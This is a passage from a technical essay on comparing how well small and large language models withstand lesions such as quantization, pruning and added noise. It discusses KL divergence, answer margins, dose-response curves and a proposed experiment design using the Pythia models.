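The average rise in loss would equal the KL divergence if the intact model's probabilities matched the true frequencies of tokens in the text. A weaker model's probabilities are usually further from them, which leaves more room for a lesion to improve some predictions by accident. The small model in the table can therefore have a KL divergence of 0.35 when its loss rises by only 0.20.

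The share of above-chance accuracy that a model keeps is the better measure of how much of an ability survives, and KL divergence is the better measure of how much the predictions changed. A paper that reports only one of the four measures could reach either conclusion about this pair, depending on which one it reports.

### Margins and changed answers

Accuracy doesn't reflect changes too small to alter the chosen answer. Suppose the right answer leads by a margin of 1 in the small model and 3 in the large one. A lesion that lowers both margins equally, by 1.5, makes only the small model get the question wrong.

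Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, measured margins on MMLU for chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families. The margin is the probability of the model's most probable option minus that of the second most probable. The table shows the average margin on questions the intact model got right, and the share of answers that changed after one method of 4-bit rounding.

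| Model | Average margin | Correct answers that changed | Incorrect answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.715 | 12.8% | 19.9% |
| Llama2-13B | 0.720 | 8.7% | 16.9% |
| Llama2-70B | 0.758 | 5.0% | 13.2% |
| Yi-6B | 0.720 | 10.3% | 23.9% |
| Yi-34B | 0.824 | 6.0% | 19.4% |

The larger models have larger margins and change fewer answers, but the average margin can't account for much of the trend. It is only 6% higher in Llama2-70B than in Llama2-7B, while the share of correct answers that changed is 61% lower. The number of changed answers depends on how many have a margin near zero and how far the rounding moved each one, and the average margin doesn't measure either. The trend also depends on the method. It reverses for the Yi models with SmoothQuant, an 8-bit method, where Yi-34B changed 36.4% of its correct answers and Yi-6B changed 28.7%.

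Incorrect answers change more often because they tend to have smaller margins. A more accurate model has fewer incorrect answers, so it can look more stable overall even if neither its correct nor its incorrect answers are more stable than another model's. For example, if a lesion changes 5% of correct answers and 15% of incorrect ones in every model, a model with 45% accuracy changes 10.5% of its answers and a model with 85% accuracy changes 6.5%. An experimenter can avoid this effect by using only questions that both intact models answer correctly.

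A lesion can also change many answers with little effect on accuracy if about as many become right as become wrong. Across six quantization methods and seven tests, Dutta and colleagues found that accuracy usually stayed within 2% of its original value, yet up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. A flat accuracy curve is therefore weak evidence that a lesion had no effect.

### Dose-response curves

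Several doses give a curve, which the experimenter can summarize by fitting a formula such as:

accuracy = chance + (intact − chance) / (1 + (dose/D₅₀)^s)

D₅₀ is the half-effect dose, and s sets how steeply accuracy falls around it. In the invented pair, the halfway point is 35% for the small model and 55% for the large one. The lesion was therefore the small model's half-effect dose and less than the large model's. Halving the raw accuracy instead would give the small model a target of 22.5%, which is below chance, so its accuracy might never fall that low.

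Comparing half-effect doses gives a result in units of dose, such as "the large model tolerates 1.8 times as much noise". This result doesn't depend directly on how well each model did before the lesion, but it leaves out the steepness of the curve, s. Suppose two models have the same half-effect dose, but s is 2 in one and 6 in the other. At half that dose, they keep 80% and 98% of their above-chance accuracy, and at twice that dose, they keep 20% and 2%. The experimenter should therefore report both the half-effect dose and s. If a curve never reaches its halfway point, the experimenter should report a lower bound on the half-effect dose instead of treating the highest dose tested as its value, since capped values can reverse a ranking.

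Jerge and Evans (2026), in *NoisyCoconut*, fitted S-shaped (sigmoid) curves to the accuracy of five models under relative noise. They fed each model's last hidden state back in as its next input, in place of a generated token, and added Gaussian noise to that vector. The noise ranged from zero to 50 times the vector's length (ρ = 0 to 50). Accuracy stayed within 2 to 5% of normal at ρ = 0.2, then fell steeply and levelled off near chance. The fits had an R² of at least 0.94 in every model.

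A linear readout with no threshold produces a similar shape, so this shape is not strong evidence for the phase transition that Jerge and Evans suggest, in which noise overwhelms the model's reasoning beyond a critical level. If c√d is 1, the formula Φ(c√d/ρ) gives an accuracy of 98% at ρ = 0.5, 84% at 1, 63% at 3 and 54% at 10. A high R² is not strong evidence either. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) warns that in similar fits, an R² near one is almost automatic when a smooth, steadily changing relationship is measured at a dozen points.

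The experiment shows that relative noise can give orderly dose-response curves in quite different models, but it does not test the effect of size because Jerge and Evans chose models of roughly similar size from several families. In gpt-oss-20B, they had to use the first layer's state because the last layer's produced degenerate text. They also define σ in two ways. In the dose-response experiment it is the ratio of lengths, but in the method's equations it is essentially the standard deviation of each coordinate. These agree only if the activations have an RMS of 1, so anyone repeating the work in other models needs to choose one.

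### How the task changes apparent robustness

Jin and colleagues pruned OPT and LLaMA models with 13 to 33 billion parameters and tested them on tasks that rely to different degrees on stored facts and on information in the prompt. For each task, they found the highest sparsity at which average accuracy across four models stayed within 5% of its value before pruning.

| Task | Highest sparsity |
|---|---|
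| Answering questions from memory (two datasets) | 30%, 40% |
| Answering with the relevant text in the prompt (two datasets) | 50%, 60% |
| Answering from a prompt that contradicts the real fact | 70% |
| Learning a rule from 32 examples in the prompt (three kinds of rule) | 60%, 60%, 70% |

The same models therefore look fragile when tested on memory and robust when tested on reading. The order of the tasks was the same with Wanda, which does not adjust the remaining weights, although the tolerated sparsities were lower for some tasks. With Wanda, the models tolerated 30% sparsity when answering from memory, 40% when answering with the text in the prompt, and 50% when learning a linear rule. Pythia-12B, pruned with SparseGPT, tolerated 20%, 30% and 50% on the same three tasks.

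Part of the gap comes from the 5% criterion, which doesn't correct for chance. A model is unlikely to guess the answer to an open question, so a 5% fall in accuracy there is a 5% loss of ability. Two of the three rule-learning tasks, however, had only two possible answers. If a model scores 75% on one of them, a 5% fall is 3.75 points, or 15% of its above-chance accuracy. A model that scores 52.6% could fall to chance and still meet the criterion. This may be why accuracy seemed to tolerate 80% sparsity on a harder version of the linear task, compared with 60% on the original.

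However, chance can't explain the result for prompts that contradict the facts. Guessing the made-up answer is just as hard as guessing the true one, yet accuracy held up at 70% sparsity. The main finding is therefore still sound, although the figures for rule learning are overstated.

Jin and colleagues found the same pattern in intact OPT models of different sizes. Going from 30 billion parameters to 13 billion reduced accuracy by more than 5% on questions answered from memory. When the prompt included the relevant text, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did nearly as well as the one with 30 billion. Pruning thus harms the abilities that depend most on size, which doesn't necessarily mean that facts are stored in especially vulnerable weights.

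This can create a size effect in an average score. Suppose a test mixes both kinds of question, and the small model can answer only those with the relevant text in the prompt, while the large model can also answer many from memory. Pruning half the weights of each model would then lower the large model's score more, only because it knew more facts before pruning.

### Matching on effect

Jin and colleagues also pruned only the attention blocks or only the feed-forward blocks of LLaMA-13B. Removing 60% of the feed-forward weights reduced accuracy on questions answered from memory by 14% more than removing 60% of the attention weights did. The two lesions harmed rule learning by similar amounts. This suggests that feed-forward blocks matter more for recalling facts, but they contain about twice as many weights, so the doses were not equal.

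An experimenter could instead match the lesions by effect, using KL divergence on text unrelated to the tasks. If two lesioned models both have a KL divergence of 0.04 on that text, but the large one has lost 40% of its above-chance accuracy in arithmetic and the small one 10%, the lesion is more selective for arithmetic in the large model. This comparison tests only selectivity, because the matching fixes overall robustness in advance.

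Equal KL divergence does not mean that equal numbers of predictions changed. Felicio compared 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models with the originals and counted how often the top token changed. A small change of size ε in the scores moves the gap between the top two tokens by an amount proportional to ε, while KL divergence grows as ε². The share of changed top tokens should therefore grow roughly as:

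share changed = κ √KL

The factor κ ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 across 54 combinations of model and text. At a KL divergence of 0.04, between 2.6% and 11% of top tokens would change, depending on the model and text.

Felicio attributes most of the variation between texts to averaging KL divergence over tokens. Suppose one model has a divergence of 0.01 at every token, and another has 0.1 at one token in ten and zero at the rest. Both average 0.01, but if the chance of a changed prediction at each token is proportional to the square root of the divergence there, the first model has 3.2 times as many changed predictions.

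Total variation avoids most of this problem. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, so moving from 60% and 40% to 45% and 55% gives 0.15. The share of changed top tokens divided by the average total variation had a median of 1.05 across the copies, and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of them. The ratio was lower for two of the models on code. Even so, total variation on the same ordinary text is a better basis than KL divergence for matching two models.

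KL divergence works well within one model and text. Nine kinds of damage, including rounding, pruning, layer removal and Gaussian noise in the weights, followed the same curve to within 5.5%. None of these lesions targeted units important for a particular task, so the experimenter should still count changed tokens when using lesions that do.

### A comparison using the Pythia models

The Pythia suite contains pairs of models that nearly separate width from depth. The figures below come from Biderman and colleagues and, for the two smallest models, from EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M* model page.

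| Models | What they share | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| 410M and 1.4B | 24 layers, 16 heads | Width of 1,024 or 2,048 |
| 2.8B and 6.9B | 32 layers, 32 heads | Width of 2,560 or 4,096 |
| 14M, 31M and 70M | 6 layers | Width of 128, 256 or 512; 4, 8 or 8 heads |
| 1B and 1.4B | Width of 2,048 | 16 or 24 layers; 8 or 16 heads |

The 1B and 1.4B models have the same width, and each of their layers has about 50 million weights. Deleting one layer from each therefore removes about the same number of weights, but a different fraction of each model. The pair is unsuitable for single-head lesions because one head is an eighth of a layer's attention in the 1B model and a sixteenth in the 1.4B model. The 410M and 1B models were also trained with a peak learning rate 50% higher than the 1.4B model's, which no choice of checkpoint can correct.

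A comparison could proceed as follows.

1. Choose two sets of checkpoints. The final ones, at step 143,000, match the models on training tokens. To match on tokens per parameter, compare the final 1.4B model (about 248 tokens per non-embedding parameter) with the 410M model at step 36,000 and the 1B model at step 95,000. On a cosine schedule that ends at a tenth of its peak, the learning rates of these earlier checkpoints would still be about 87% and 33% of their peaks. This could favour the smaller models, so an advantage for the 1.4B model would be convincing but an advantage for a smaller one would not. A short decay run from each earlier checkpoint would reduce the problem.

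2. Choose tests on which every model does better than chance. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, found that Pythia models up to 410M only guess on ARC-Challenge, LogiQA, WinoGrande and WSC, but beat chance on ARC-Easy, LAMBADA, PIQA and SciQ. Also measure loss, KL divergence and total variation on the same held-out text. All Pythia models use the same tokenizer, so their predictions are for the same tokens.

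3. Measure the intact models. Record the RMS of the activations at every layer, with tokens that have massive activations kept separate, and estimate the cosine c for the decisions in the tests.

4. Add isotropic noise after one layer at a time, at eight or more values of ρ, such as 0.05 to 6.4 in steps of two. Extend the range if accuracy hasn't reached chance. For the depth pair, layers 4, 8 and 12 of the 1B model correspond to layers 6, 12 and 18 of the 1.4B model. Repeat with the same σ in both models and with noise confined to a task subspace. In separate runs, zero equal fractions of the feed-forward units, and delete two of the 1B model's layers and three of the 1.4B model's, which is an eighth of each.

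5. Draw at least 20 random lesions for each type of lesion and layer. Scale the same noise vector up through all the doses, and add units to the same random set, so that each draw gives a complete curve. Narrower models will probably need more draws for equal precision.

6. Repeat the experiment on models trained from different random seeds, where they exist, and treat each training run as one observation. A thousand lesions of one model are still evidence about one model.

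7. Before running the main experiment, choose one response measure and one layer position for the main result. Fit a curve to each training run and report the ratio of the half-effect doses. To get a confidence interval, resample the training runs, lesions and test questions together.

8. Match the models on total variation and compare the damage across tasks. Then use joint lesions to test for backups.

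Training seeds are the weakest part of this design. Van der Wal and colleagues provide ten runs at each of five sizes (14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M), but none at 1B or above. If the 410M and 1.4B sizes did not differ in noise tolerance, the single 1.4B run would still tolerate more noise than all ten 410M runs one time in 11. Two of the 410M runs, seeds 3 and 4, also had sudden spikes in training loss and ended with unusually low accuracy, so the experimenter should report results with and without them.

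The three smallest models allow a fully replicated test of width, with ten runs at each size and the same peak learning rate. But they trained on between 15,900 and 252,000 tokens per non-embedding parameter, far more than most models. Van der Wal and colleagues also found that the accuracy of models below 410M fell partway through training. The 14M model at step 9,000 and the 31M model at step 36,000 match the final 70M model on tokens per parameter, but comparing them has the same problem of unequal learning-rate decay. Any trend among such small models may also depend on a few decisive units, so it needs support from the larger pairs.

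Models that differ only in seed also disagree on individual questions. On ARC-Easy and SciQ, agreement between seeds was about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So if a lesion harms performance on different questions in a 410M and a 1.4B model, the experimenter should check how much the affected questions differ between two 410M models trained with different seeds before attributing the difference to size.

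### What each explanation predicts

Suppose the 1.4B model looks more robust than the 410M model at the final checkpoints. Each row of the last table shows what to expect if one explanation for this difference were the only cause. "Larger" means the larger model should look more robust, "equal" means the models should match, and "open" means there is no firm prediction. The measure is the half-effect dose for noise and the average share of the decision margin lost for removed units. Accuracy is less suitable for removed units because it can make separate components look like backups.

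Removing the same fraction of units from each model distinguishes redundancy from distributed representation, because the larger model should keep a larger share of its margin only if it has backups.

The width doubles in this pair, so width geometry predicts that the half-effect dose under equal ρ will be 1.4 times as high if c stays the same. A distributed representation could still give the larger model an advantage in the subspace test if some of the directions it uses for the task lie outside the chosen subspace.

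At equal training tokens, the larger model has seen fewer tokens per parameter, which should favour it under every lesion. Matching checkpoints on tokens per parameter should remove this bias and could reverse the larger model's advantage. The quantization law fitted to Pythia predicts that the 1.4B model's loss rises 1.4 times less than the smaller model's at equal tokens, but 1.5 times more at equal tokens per parameter.

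The table has no column for matching on effect because it tests only selectivity. Several causes can operate together, so the results in the last column show only that an explanation is not the main cause.

| Explanation | Same fraction of units removed | Same σ | Same ρ | Same ρ within the task subspace | Same ρ and tokens per parameter | Result that would rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
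| Redundancy | Larger | Open | Open | Open | Open | Joint lesions, including sets of three or more, show no more backup in the larger model |
| Distributed representation | Equal | Open | Open | Larger if the subspace misses some task directions | Open | In the larger model, a few units do most of the work even after matching for activation energy |
| Activation scale | Equal | Larger | Equal | Equal | Equal | The advantage is just as large at equal ρ as at equal σ |
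| Width geometry | Equal | Larger | Larger | Equal | Larger | The advantage remains in a subspace that captures the whole task, or far exceeds the ratio of the models' c√d values |
| Training level | Larger | Larger | Larger | Larger | Equal or reversed | The advantage is just as large at equal tokens per parameter, after complete learning-rate schedules |
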